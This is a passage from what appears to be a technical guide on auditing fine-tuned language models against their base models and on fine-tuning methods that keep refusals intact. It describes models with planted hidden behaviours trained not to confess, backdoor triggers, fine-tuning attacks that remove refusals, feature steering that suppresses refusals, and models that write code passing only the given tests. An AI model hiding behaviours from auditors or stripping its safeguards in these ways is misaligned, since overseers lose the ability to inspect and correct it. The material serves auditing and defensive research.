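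This is impressive, but a related word is only a clue. Kocher and colleagues could match tokens to beliefs because they had the full list of beliefs. An auditor without that list would see "aluminum", "iron" and "atomic", and would still have to work out that the model tends to add atomic numbers when it mentions a chemical element. Some matches, such as "math" and "Tech", are so general that they would hardly narrow the search.

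The choice of text also matters here, though less than the choice of prompts does when comparing answers. Words for colours, which match a belief about answers in Spanish, appeared with multilingual text. The word "odds", which matches a belief about how to write probabilities, appeared with school mathematics problems. Neither had appeared with general web text.

Mixing ordinary web text into the training data often had the side effect of raising the probability of pornographic words, perhaps because earlier training had suppressed them and the web text undid that. Vendors that mix in general text to prevent forgetting, as Thomson Reuters did, have a reason to run this check.

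Diff Mining can miss lost refusals because it lists the tokens that became more likely after fine-tuning. Lost refusals would show up as tokens that became less likely, such as "sorry" at the start of an answer. An auditor could look for these by swapping the two models and using harmful requests as the text, but Kocher and colleagues did not test this.

Kempf and colleagues tried a method that looks for the individual positions where two models' token probabilities differ most, but it found mainly formatting differences, such as one dollar sign or two around an equation. Diff Mining probably does better because it adds up small shifts across thousands of positions.

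### Exaggerating the difference

A tester can also use the probabilities to make rare behaviour common enough to see. The tester generates text from an artificial model that goes further in the direction fine-tuning took:

log p_new(v) = log p_tuned(v) + α Δ(v) + constant,

where α sets how far to go. If a token has a probability of one in a million in the starting model and one in 10,000 in the tuned model, α = 1 raises it by another factor of 100, to about 1%. Kocher and colleagues warn that pushing too hard makes the text incoherent.

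The same idea works in reverse. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) extrapolates from the tuned model back past the starting model to bring out failures that fine-tuning had suppressed. In either direction, the artificial model shows which behaviours to look for, but the tester still has to check the real model to find out how often they occur.

### Access and cost

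| Method | What the tester needs | Size of a typical run |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | Answers from both models | 3,000 answers, plus calls to the comparing model and judge |
| Agent that writes prompts | Answers from both models | Up to 10 rounds; Google DeepMind repeated this 50 times |
| Diff Mining | Token probabilities from both models, with the same tokenizer | 30,000 positions in each model |
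| Exaggerating the difference | Token probabilities from both models while generating | Both models run for every token |

None of this is expensive by the standards of an audit. Pope and colleagues spent about $0.09 to propose and check each claim, or about $18 for the 200 claims in one of their comparisons. The time people spend reading the results is a larger burden than this expense.

A buyer who has only an API can always compare the two models' answers. Diff Mining may also be possible if the service returns the probabilities of the most likely tokens, as some do. But if it returns only the top five, and the two models' lists barely overlap, few tokens will have probabilities from both models to subtract.

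When the vendor hides the starting model, the tester can compare the product with a likely candidate, as anyone could compare Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5 once Composer 2's origin was known. If the guess is wrong, the results will mix the effects of fine-tuning with differences between two unrelated models. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that a version of the exaggeration method also works without the starting model, using a model with a safety prompt as the reference. The evidence comes from the 56 test models with planted behaviours that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues released with *AuditBench* (2026), so it may not carry over to commercial products. A buyer can also save the product's answers to a fixed set of prompts and compare them with the answers from each later version. This shows what an update changed, but not what the original fine-tuning changed.

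### Deciding which differences matter

Anthropic notes that a single comparison of two models' internals can produce thousands of differences, of which only a small fraction may be real risks. It adds that the comparison doesn't show whether the developer intended a given difference. Comparing the models' answers produces shorter lists, but someone still has to read them.

Before acting on a claim, the auditor should confirm it with a paired test on new prompts and read some of the answers. A partly wrong claim can pass the automatic check, because it only has to give the judge enough information to tell the models apart. Judges are also inconsistent. The one Kempf and colleagues used classified the phrase "especially for women" as assuming a female user in one answer but not in another.

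Even a confirmed difference can be hard to interpret. When Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro, the agent reported that the older model often added a suicide helpline number when it refused to explain how to make a weapon, while the newer one gave the number only if the user mentioned self-harm. A company that sells a programming assistant might prefer the newer behaviour because it removes an irrelevant message, but a mental-health service might prefer the older one.

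## Comparing the weights and activations of the two models

Comparing answers or token probabilities can reveal a change only if the test text brings it out. An auditor who has both sets of weights can also look for changes inside the models. The natural starting point is the weight difference, which for each matrix is

ΔW = W_tuned − W_start.

Subtracting one file from the other is easy. The hard part is working out what billions of small numbers mean for the model's behaviour.

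### The size and rank of a weight difference

The overall size of ΔW (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) shows how far training moved a matrix. It is a poor guide to behaviour, because the effect on any given input also depends on direction. A standard technique called singular value decomposition writes the difference as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece detects one pattern v in the matrix's input and adds a fixed pattern u to its output. The singular value σ sets the strength of this effect, and the pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. The number of pieces is the rank of ΔW.

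Suppose training adds a rank-one update, uvᵀ, to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of random numbers, and the update is 1% of the matrix's overall size (Frobenius norm). For a typical input, the output changes by about 1%. But for an input that points along v, the change is about 64% as large as the normal output, because the whole update acts on that input. Real weights aren't random, but the example shows how a small update can change a few answers a lot while barely affecting most others.

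The rank alone can mislead, because it counts a tiny piece the same as a large one. Auditors therefore also use the stable rank:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

A weight difference with singular values of 8, 3 and 1 has a rank of 3 but a stable rank of 74/64, or about 1.16, because one direction accounts for most of the change. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a research post, plots the stable ranks of the matrices in one LoRA-trained test model, and most are between 1 and 2.

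A few strong directions can be useful before anyone knows what they mean. *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring* reports that the strongest directions corresponded to the behaviour that fine-tuning had taught. The researchers detected almost every use of a backdoor (a behaviour that a secret trigger switches on) by checking whether the model's activations lined up with those directions while it ran. A company could run such a monitor without knowing the trigger.

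### Activation differences on ordinary text

A direction in the weights is a list of thousands of numbers with no label. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, describe a way to turn a related quantity into words. They run the same 10,000 pieces of web text through both models and record the activations h in a middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position j they calculate the average difference:

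δⱼ = average of (h_tuned,ⱼ − h_start,ⱼ).

Averaging over many texts mostly cancels out differences that depend on the particular text. With 10,000 texts, it shrinks random variation by a factor of 100, so even a slight shift is detectable if it is present on every input.

To translate δ into words, the researchers give the model a prompt that repeats one word after another, which sets up a pattern of copying. They then replace the activation at the last token with a scaled copy of δ and look at the most likely next words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top words included "Culinary" and "masterful". Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training topic.

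They also add δ to the tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary questions, as strongly as they can without making the text incoherent. This brings out the style of the training data. When they did this to a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer began, "Triple the risk to make returns?"

The team then tested whether this information helps an auditor. AI agents based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each of 33 small and medium-sized models had been trained to do. The models had been trained to treat false claims as true, give harmful advice, express a love of cats or play a word-guessing game. Some agents received the translated words and the exaggerated answers, while others could only question the two models.

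| What the agent had | Prompts it could send to both models | Found the broad purpose | Found specific details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with no questions did better than the agent with 50. The advantage was smallest for the word-guessing models, which, when asked, openly revealed what they had learned.

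The method also works when the tuned model is compared with the wrong model, which is a common mistake. Minder and colleagues compared ten of the test models with the raw text predictor instead of the chat model each was tuned from. The difference then included all the original developer's chat training, but the agent identified the planted topic about as well as before.

### Crosscoders

An average difference gives one summary of the change at each position, which may blend several changes together. A *crosscoder* tries to separate them. It extends the sparse autoencoder, which breaks one model's activations into recognisable features, to two models at once. For each token, it encodes both models' activations into a single list of features z, keeps only the strongest few, and uses them to rebuild each model's activations:

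x_start ≈ D_start z and x_tuned ≈ D_tuned z.

Each feature has one column in D_start and another in D_tuned. If d_start and d_tuned are the lengths of those columns, the ratio

R = d_tuned / (d_start + d_tuned)

shows where the feature belongs. A value near 0.5 means that both models use it, and a value near 1 means that it matters almost only in the tuned model.

Crosscoders can miss features that fine-tuning added. A shared feature helps rebuild both models' activations, while a new one helps with only one model's, so training favours shared features when the crosscoder has room for only a few. Some early versions also made shared features look new, because the penalty they used to limit the number of active features could shrink a shared feature to nothing in one model or split it in two.

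Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, tackle the missed features. They reserve 80% of the feature list for differences between the two models and add a term to the training loss:

‖(x_tuned − x_start) − (D_tuned − D_start) z′‖²,

where z′ leaves out the features set aside as shared. The crosscoder therefore has to explain the difference itself, however small. The training text includes answers written by each model, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more prominent.

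The method found a relevant feature for all ten test models, which had 1 to 9 billion weights. An earlier design found one for six of them, and a standard crosscoder for about half or fewer. The team counted a feature only if strengthening or weakening it had the expected effect. For example, strengthening the baking feature in the untuned model made the model agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, a claim it had correctly denied before.

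A more important result for safety came from the models trained on harmful advice, where the crosscoder found a feature linked to refusals as well as one for bad advice. Weakening the refusal feature made the model comply with harmful requests, and strengthening it made the model refuse harmless ones. An auditor could find such a feature without first deciding to test refusals.

Kassem and colleagues report no "method-level false positives", by which they mean test models on which a method found nothing useful. Most people would call these misses. Their separate comparison of two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B gives better evidence about false alarms. Every feature reserved for differences had a ratio between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked specific to one copy. This is reassuring, but it covers only one pair of models, and a real audit also has to distinguish harmful differences from harmless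 ones.

The team also had a language model infer each test model's training from the crosscoder's output alone. The language model's scores were about as good as the best published ones for activation differences, except on the cat-loving model, where activation differences did better. Training the crosscoder took about 200 million tokens, while averaging activations takes only 50,000 token positions in each model, so it makes sense to try the average first and train a crosscoder if the average is unclear or several changes seem to be mixed together.

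### Comparing models with different designs

Subtracting one model's weights or activations from the other's only works if the two models have the same internal layout. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) describes the method behind Anthropic's "diff" tool, which can compare unrelated models. A buyer might need it when a vendor replaces the model its product runs on with one from another developer.

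Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder has three sections, one for features that both models share and one for each model's own features. A feature in one model's section can't help reconstruct the other model's activations. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, this design recovered more of the 102 than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false alarms. They consider this a good trade-off for a safety audit because missing a danger is worse than making an unnecessary check.

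They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. They found a feature in the Qwen and DeepSeek models for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made Qwen willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. A feature in the OpenAI model controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, and strongly amplifying it made the model treat a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe as copyrighted. A feature for American exceptionalism in Llama was less convincing, because amplifying it changed the answers but suppressing it had no notable effect.

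Anthropic reports that the Communist Party feature appeared in all five repeat runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four. The company had not tried the method on frontier models when it published these results in March 2026. The number of features in each model's own section doesn't show how much the two models differ, because the researchers choose the size of each section before training. A buyer should ask which features changed behaviour when someone turned them up or down.

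### Training a model to describe its own changes

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) introduces Diff Interpretation Tuning, which makes the tuned model itself describe how it changed. The researchers first fine-tune many copies of one starting model, each in a known way. They then train a single LoRA, the adapter, so that any of these copies answers a question such as "How has your behaviour changed?" correctly. If θ₀ is the starting model's weights and τᵢ the change in copy i, the training lowers

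L(φ) = −Σᵢ log π(correct descriptionᵢ | question; θ₀ + τᵢ + φ),

where φ is the adapter. Only φ changes during this training. Because the same adapter has to produce a different description for each copy, it must draw on τᵢ. An auditor can then add it to a new fine-tune of the same starting model and ask the question.

The method worked in two trials, one on reporting hidden behaviours and one on summarising new knowledge. Someone could train and share one adapter for each popular open model, and using it would then take a few seconds. But the auditor needs an adapter trained for the exact starting model. An adapter trained only on descriptions of planted quirks may also describe a gradual loss of caution as a quirk, or miss it.

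Models can also describe changes that did not happen. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that researchers added a round of preference training to reduce these false descriptions. A fluent description can be persuasive even when it is wrong, so it needs the same check on new prompts as any other claim about what changed.

### AuditBench: which tools help an auditor?

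Each of these methods looks good in its own paper, usually on test models that its inventors chose. AuditBench (Sheshadri et al.) lets researchers score different tools on the same 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours are obvious, such as flattering the user, while others appear only in particular situations, such as giving only praise to users who work at Anthropic or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

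The researchers started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either supervised training on answers that concealed the behaviour or a form of preference training that also penalised confessions. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

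An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It always had ordinary chat access and usually one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour.

| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, many prompts | The model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
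| User sampling, many prompts | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, many prompts | The tester fixes the first words of the answer | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | Another auditing agent's conversations with the model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a direction associated with honesty to the activations | 22.3% |

In each of the three best tools, a helper model writes many different prompts and returns all the answers. None of the three reads the target model's internals. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. A hosted product might not allow these techniques, because they bypass the usual chat format.

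Tools that read or alter activations helped in some cases. One test model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with features from a sparse autoencoder, 14 with a tool that describes activations in words, and 15 with prefilling with many prompts. On the models that had gone through the preference training, tools that read or alter activations did slightly worse on average than ordinary chat.

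Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap", meaning that a tool can produce good evidence that the agent then fails to use. In one case, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent never worked out that the model was writing code that only passed the given tests. Honesty steering caused a different problem, because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those. The gap may narrow as agents improve.

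The tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested examine only the tuned model, and the agent had no starting model to compare it with, so these results don't show that comparing internals is useless. The scoring is also lenient in one respect, because it doesn't penalise nine wrong guesses, whereas an auditor would have a harder time if only one of ten accusations sent to a vendor were correct.

### Keeping only the strongest direction

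*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* describes a method that does use the starting model. The researchers replace each weight difference with its strongest piece alone:

W_start + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ.

They then ask the resulting model 15 general questions, such as what quirk it would normally avoid mentioning. GPT-5 makes ten guesses based on the answers.

The strongest piece might contain the planted behaviour, while the weaker ones contain the training not to confess it. If so, dropping the weaker pieces would leave a model that still has the behaviour but no longer hides it. The researchers say they have not confirmed this explanation.

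The method succeeded in 85 to 98% of audits of the document-trained models, but in only 18 to 38% of audits of the conversation-trained ones. At best, the method undoes the training not to confess. Before that training, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the conversation-trained ones 10.5%. The gap is perhaps because only the documents described the behaviour in words. The audit scores aren't strictly comparable with those in the table above, because GPT-5 made the guesses instead of Claude Haiku 4.5.

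*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 conference paper, compares the same technique, keeping the strongest direction, with its version of exaggerating the difference in token probabilities. The two performed about equally well, so an auditor who can get token probabilities but not weights may lose little by using exaggeration.

The method worked much less well on the model with 52 planted beliefs about what AI graders like. The strongest piece alone revealed none of the beliefs. Keeping two or three pieces revealed three, out of a maximum of ten because only ten guesses were allowed. A commercial fine-tune changes many things at once, so it probably resembles this model more than it resembles most AuditBench models.

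An auditor who already suspects a particular behaviour can also test for it by training the model to show it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that models with a hidden behaviour showed it more readily than models without it when researchers trained only 3 to 25% of the weights towards that behaviour. This distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary Qwen3-14B. Training too many weights removed the difference, presumably because any model can then learn the behaviour.

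### Are the test models too easy?

Researchers who developed several of these methods doubt that planted behaviours are a fair test, because training on 40,000 documents about one subject can bias the model towards that subject all the time. Minder and colleagues checked this by replacing the part of the tuned model's activations that lay along δ with the starting model's values. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tried, while predictions on ordinary web text improved in two of them. The trace therefore looks like overfitting, a bias that improves predictions on the training data but worsens them elsewhere.

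If that is right, more varied data should weaken the trace, and it did. Adding one ordinary web document for every ten about the false fact already made a clear difference. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the broad topic. In one small Llama model, part of the decline came from poorer learning, because the model also believed the false facts less. The other models lost much of the trace while losing less of the belief. (Diff Mining held up better on such mixtures.)

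For models trained on harmful advice, mixing ordinary conversations into the training data weakened the trace, but the models still misbehaved almost as much. A faint trace is therefore not evidence of a small change in behaviour. Training all the weights instead of a LoRA made little difference to the trace, and if anything strengthened it slightly.

A test can also be unfairly hard if the model rarely shows its planted behaviour, and an auditor that misses such a behaviour isn't necessarily a poor one. Google DeepMind blamed the test model when its comparison agent missed the Gemma model's assumption that users are women. A good benchmark therefore has to confirm that each model shows its planted behaviour, as AuditBench does by running 50 scenarios on every model.

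### What this means for a commercial model

Minder and colleagues also examined models that weren't fine-tuned for an auditing experiment. They compared three raw text predictors with their chat versions and found no clear trace of the general chat training. They found only a faint trace in three models that other researchers had adapted to biomedical, food and satellite images. Even so, an agent that saw the activation differences and asked no questions described the training better than an agent that asked 50 questions. The first agent's advantage mostly disappeared when it could ask five questions, because it got sidetracked. It also couldn't send images, which made these models harder to question.

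A customer-service model trained only on support messages would probably leave a readable trace, since its data is about as narrow as the test models'. Thomson Reuters' models probably wouldn't, because a third of their continued pretraining data was general text. The company's edit to reduce political bias may also be hard to find. The edit to each matrix had rank 1, so singular value decomposition would isolate it in a model with no other changes, but in the finished model it is combined with the changes from training on 200 billion tokens. Outsiders could check whether the edit is still detectable, because the weights of Thomson-1.0-Small and Qwen3.6-35B are both public.

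Researchers used supervised training to instil nearly all the behaviours above, so the results are weak evidence about whether these comparisons would reveal what reinforcement learning rewarded in a model like Tenet.

None of these methods can guarantee that a model has no deliberately hidden behaviour. A behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger may not affect activations on other text, and the AuditBench results show that training a model not to disclose such behaviour makes it harder to audit. In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods of studying models' internals can deal with the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

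The methods are more useful for deciding what to test next. The choice of text matters here as well, because an average over random web pages mainly picks up changes that are always present, while a lost refusal affects only harmful requests. An auditor worried about safety could compare activations on harmful requests and on closely matched harmless ones, then translate the difference into words. The size of the difference would not be enough on its own, since Hawkins and colleagues found that a similar measure predicted harm poorly. If words such as "sorry" have weakened on harmful requests, a paired refusal test can show whether the answers changed too.

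## Training methods that preserve safety behaviour

A vendor that controls the training run can try to prevent a loss of safety instead of looking for it afterwards. Most of the methods for doing this are versions of one idea, which is to add a penalty to the training loss:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ D(θ).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and L_task measures how badly the model does on the new task. D measures how far its answers have moved from the starting model's on a set of safety-relevant prompts, such as harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over those prompts:

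D(θ) = average over x of Σ_y π_start(y | x) log[π_start(y | x) / π_θ(y | x)],

where π(y | x) is the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x. D is zero if the two models behave identically on those prompts.

λ sets how much task performance the vendor will give up to limit the drift. Suppose one version of a legal model has a task loss of 0.80 and a drift of 0.50, and a more cautious version has a task loss of 0.85 and a drift of 0.05. With λ = 0.05, the totals (task loss plus λ times drift) are 0.825 and 0.853, so training would produce the first version. With λ = 0.2, they are 0.90 and 0.86, so it would produce the cautious one.

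The penalty covers only behaviour that the chosen prompts bring out. It also preserves the starting model's faults, because it rewards similarity to that model whether or not the behaviour is safe.

### Accidents and attacks

A vendor can weaken a model's safety behaviour by accident, or a customer of a training service can do it on purpose by uploading harmful answers. A method can work well in one case and badly in the other. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested SaLoRA, a version of LoRA that keeps the weight update away from directions linked to safety. After SaLoRA training on harmless data, a small Llama model refused 99% of harmful requests. When 5% of the training data was harmful, attacks still succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 94% or more for ordinary LoRA. Even the 99% is weak evidence that SaLoRA protects safety, because harmless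 training didn't reduce refusals with ordinary LoRA either. The model refused 82% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 95% after it.

### Gentler training settings

The easiest method is to choose the training settings carefully. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor settings cause much of the safety loss that people blame on fine-tuning itself. They trained Llama models on Dolly, Alpaca and a third public instruction dataset. By adjusting the learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps, they reduced unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% without making the models less useful. They identified unsafe answers by keyword matching, a method that can misclassify an answer that neither apologises nor helps.

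They also propose keeping a running average of the weights:

θ_avg ← β θ_avg + (1 − β) θ.

The average starts from the original weights and moves slowly. With β = 0.99, for example, the original weights would still make up 37% of the average after 100 steps. Kim and colleagues report that averaging did better than existing methods that need extra safety data.

The learning rate also mattered in other experiments. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that harmfulness rose to a plateau once the learning rate passed 5 × 10⁻⁵. The models in that study were trained on harmless examples picked because they were likely to damage safety, so the threshold may differ for ordinary data.

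Lowering the learning rate to preserve safety behaviour can also lower task accuracy. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on seven tasks, including medical questions and programming. Raising the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ made the models lose much more of their safety behaviour on most tasks, but it also generally improved task accuracy. A vendor that chooses the rate by task score alone will therefore tend to choose a less safe one. Even at the lower rate, Mistral-7B, which had the weakest safety training to begin with, became substantially less safe.

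The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, may also matter. In a LessWrong post about emergent misalignment, Jason reports that optimisers that concentrate a LoRA update in fewer directions cause more misalignment. Much of the misalignment also seems to come from continuing to train after the model has learned the task. If the same holds for harmless data, the vendor could avoid much of the damage by stopping at that point, without losing task performance.

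### Mixing in safety examples

A vendor can also add harmful requests paired with good refusals to the training data. This leaves the loss formula unchanged, and the refusals counteract the habit of answering everything. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that training data with about 5% refusals is often enough for a model to answer about 95% of toxic prompts safely.

The choice of safety examples can matter more than their number. Zhang and colleagues added one safety example for every 100 task examples, from either BeaverTails or Aegis, two public collections. The table shows the results for Llama3-8B-Instruct. MedQA is a set of medical exam questions.

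| Safety data added | Attack success, average of seven tasks | Attack success after MedQA training | MedQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 14.9% | 62.4% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 78.4% | 61.9% |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 11.6% | 61.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 3.3% | 62.7% |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3% | 0.8% | 61.4% |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails made the model far less safe than adding no safety data. The researchers blame low-quality examples in that collection, so a vendor should read a sample of any safety dataset before using it. On MedQA, random Aegis data helped Llama but raised Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate from 17.5% to 27.1%.

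DataRx looks for refusals that the model has not yet learned. It first computes two average activations, C_refuse from 100 refusals and C_comply from 100 harmful answers. It then scores any request and answer d by

s(d) = cos(h(d), C_refuse) − cos(h(d), C_comply),

where h(d) is the model's activation at the end of the answer, and averages the score over all layers. For each harmful request in the collection, the software compares the score of the recommended refusal with the score of the model's own answer. A large gap means that the model currently handles the request badly, so DataRx selects the examples with the largest gaps. The trainer needs access to the model's activations and has to run the model on every candidate.

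Much of DataRx's benefit may come from its filter, which keeps only examples in which the answer refuses a harmful request. A simpler method that applied the same filter and then balanced the types of harm reached 6.0% with Aegis, close to DataRx's 4.3%. With BeaverTails the gap was larger (27.9% against 13.7%). For both Llama and Qwen, six of DataRx's seven accuracy figures are identical for the two safety datasets, which suggests that someone copied one set by mistake.

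#### Avoiding over-refusal

Adding refusals to the training data can make a model refuse too much. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that each increase in safety data improved safety by less than the one before and made the model noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests.

The balance of the training data seems to matter more than the number of refusal examples. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a mistake made in training a small Brazilian Portuguese model. The team increased the refusal examples to 1,539 but kept the same number of general examples, so the general examples' share of the data fell from about 49% to 10.6%. Over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring the proportion fixed most of the problem, but the model still refused some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis. Adding more examples of good answers to such requests fixed this as well. The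 team compared these versions on only 34 harmless prompts, so the size of each change is uncertain.

Training on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones helps for the same reason. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) added one such prompt for every harmful prompt in the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model. Refusals of ordinary harmless requests fell from 32–36% to 14–17%, while the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 2–3% to 5–8%. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) also found its best balance with a one-to-one mix, using 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 examples that discourage over-refusal.

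The wording of the safety answers also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared answers that only refuse, answers that only explain the reasons for refusing, and answers that do both. Models trained on the reasons alone refused fewer harmless requests, and this held for training sets with 256 to 2,048 safety examples.

### Choosing task data that limits drift

A vendor with more task data than it needs can leave out the examples that would most damage safety behaviour, as *DataShield* (2026) proposes. The experiment by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, showed how much the choice of examples can matter even when all the data is harmless.

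Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, choose examples by solving a version of the problem at the start of this section. Instead of penalising drift, they set a budget for it:

maximise −gᵀΔθ, subject to ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ ≤ ρ and ‖Δθ‖ ≤ ε.

Here Δθ is the change in the weights, g is the gradient of the task loss, and −gᵀΔθ is the expected improvement on the task. F is the Fisher information matrix, measured on reference prompts where the vendor wants behaviour to stay the same. For small changes, ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ is approximately the KL divergence D. The budget is ρ, and ε limits the size of the update. When both limits bind, the best update points along

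−(F + αI)⁻¹g,

where I is the identity matrix and α is a positive number that depends on the two limits.

Suppose the task gradient has equal components in two directions, and the reference behaviour is sensitive only to the first, with F equal to 9 in the first direction and 0 in the second. With α = 1, the formula divides the first component by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. This update gives 77% of the task improvement of an equally long step straight down the gradient, with only 2% of the drift.

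The software then picks training examples one at a time so that their combined gradient comes as close as possible to this ideal update. The vendor fine-tunes the model on the selected examples in the ordinary way. The method requires a small set of excellent task examples, a set of reference prompts, and enough computing power to calculate a gradient for every candidate example.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on programming, medical questions, emotional-support conversations and general instructions. They report that it performed competitively on these tasks and did less damage to the behaviour they chose to protect.

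The budget gives only a weak guarantee. By a standard inequality, a drift of D can raise the average probability of any chosen set of bad answers to the reference prompts by at most √(D/2). A drift of 0.02 allows a rise of up to 10 percentage points, and guaranteeing a rise of no more than 1 point would require D to stay below 0.0002. In practice, the vendor has to find a good budget by trial.

The method also calculates all its gradients before training starts. If Springer and colleagues are right that training gradually turns towards the sensitive directions, a selection that looks safe at the start may become less safe during a long training run.

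### Holding the first tokens near the original

Since a refusal often depends on its opening words, a vendor can restrict how much training changes those words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) describes a loss that does this. In effect, it multiplies the training signal for each token by

w = 2[1 − σ(βr)], with r = log(π_θ / π_start),

where π_θ and π_start are the probabilities that the current and starting models give the token, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). As training makes a token more likely than it was in the starting model, r grows and the signal weakens. A larger β makes it weaken sooner, so the first few tokens get a larger β than the rest. If training has made a token four times as likely, the signal falls to 12% of its normal strength with β = 2, but only to 93% with β = 0.1.

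The trainer needs the starting model's probabilities on the task data but no safety examples. At the first step r is zero, so the constraint has no effect yet. The learning rate therefore rises gradually over the first ten steps, so that training doesn't break the model's refusals before the constraint takes effect. The experiments also used conservative settings, with a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

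However, a model that starts to refuse may still go on to produce harmful content. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, trained a Qwen programming model on harmful data and tested it on 110 harmful requests. For 32 of them, the model still had at least a 90% probability of opening with a refusal. In 22 of those 32, it began to refuse and then produced harmful content.

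### Freezing layers and restricting the weight update

Some methods prevent fine-tuning from changing the parts of a model that seem to produce refusals. The simplest method freezes certain layers. Others restrict the direction of the weight update. *AsFT* (2025), for example, treats the difference between a chat model's weights and those of the base model it was trained from as the safe direction, and penalises weight changes at right angles to it. This requires the weights of both models. The method reduced harmful answers at penalty strengths from 0.1 to 10, so the penalty needs little adjustment.

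Layer freezing largely preserved refusals when its inventors tested it on ordinary instructions and on data with a hidden trigger. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, gave it a harder test. They used LoRA to train six models with 7 to 14 billion weights on 100 harmful examples. Then they replaced the damaged model's activations with the original model's, one layer at a time, to find the depth at which refusals came back. They froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the training.

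The freeze did not preserve refusals. When the researchers froze 18 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate still fell from over 90% to 1% or less. On the other five models it fell to 3% or less. The damage had moved to the layers that the attack could still change. Before the freeze, copying the original activations at layer 15 was enough to restore refusals in Llama, but afterwards the researchers had to copy them at layer 27 or 28.

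Refusal rates alone understate how much freezing helped. On all six models, freezing reduced the share of answers that Llama Guard rated unsafe, in one case from 89–95% to 23–63%. Many of the answers it rated safe contained a legal or ethical warning but no explicit refusal.

Freezing also helped when only a little of the data was harmful. With 5% harmful data, the frozen Llama model learned its task and still refused 74–92% of harmful requests. With 15%, it refused only 8–14%. Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing can protect a customer whose data is slightly contaminated by accident, but that it does not protect against anyone who can choose the proportion of harmful data.

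### Preserving the refusal subspace

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protect the model's activations instead of its layers. They keep all the original weights fixed and train small modules that edit the activations at chosen layers, changing h to h̃. Before training, they find a small set of directions in the starting model's activations that control refusals. If P is the matrix that picks out the part of an edit lying along those directions, the loss is

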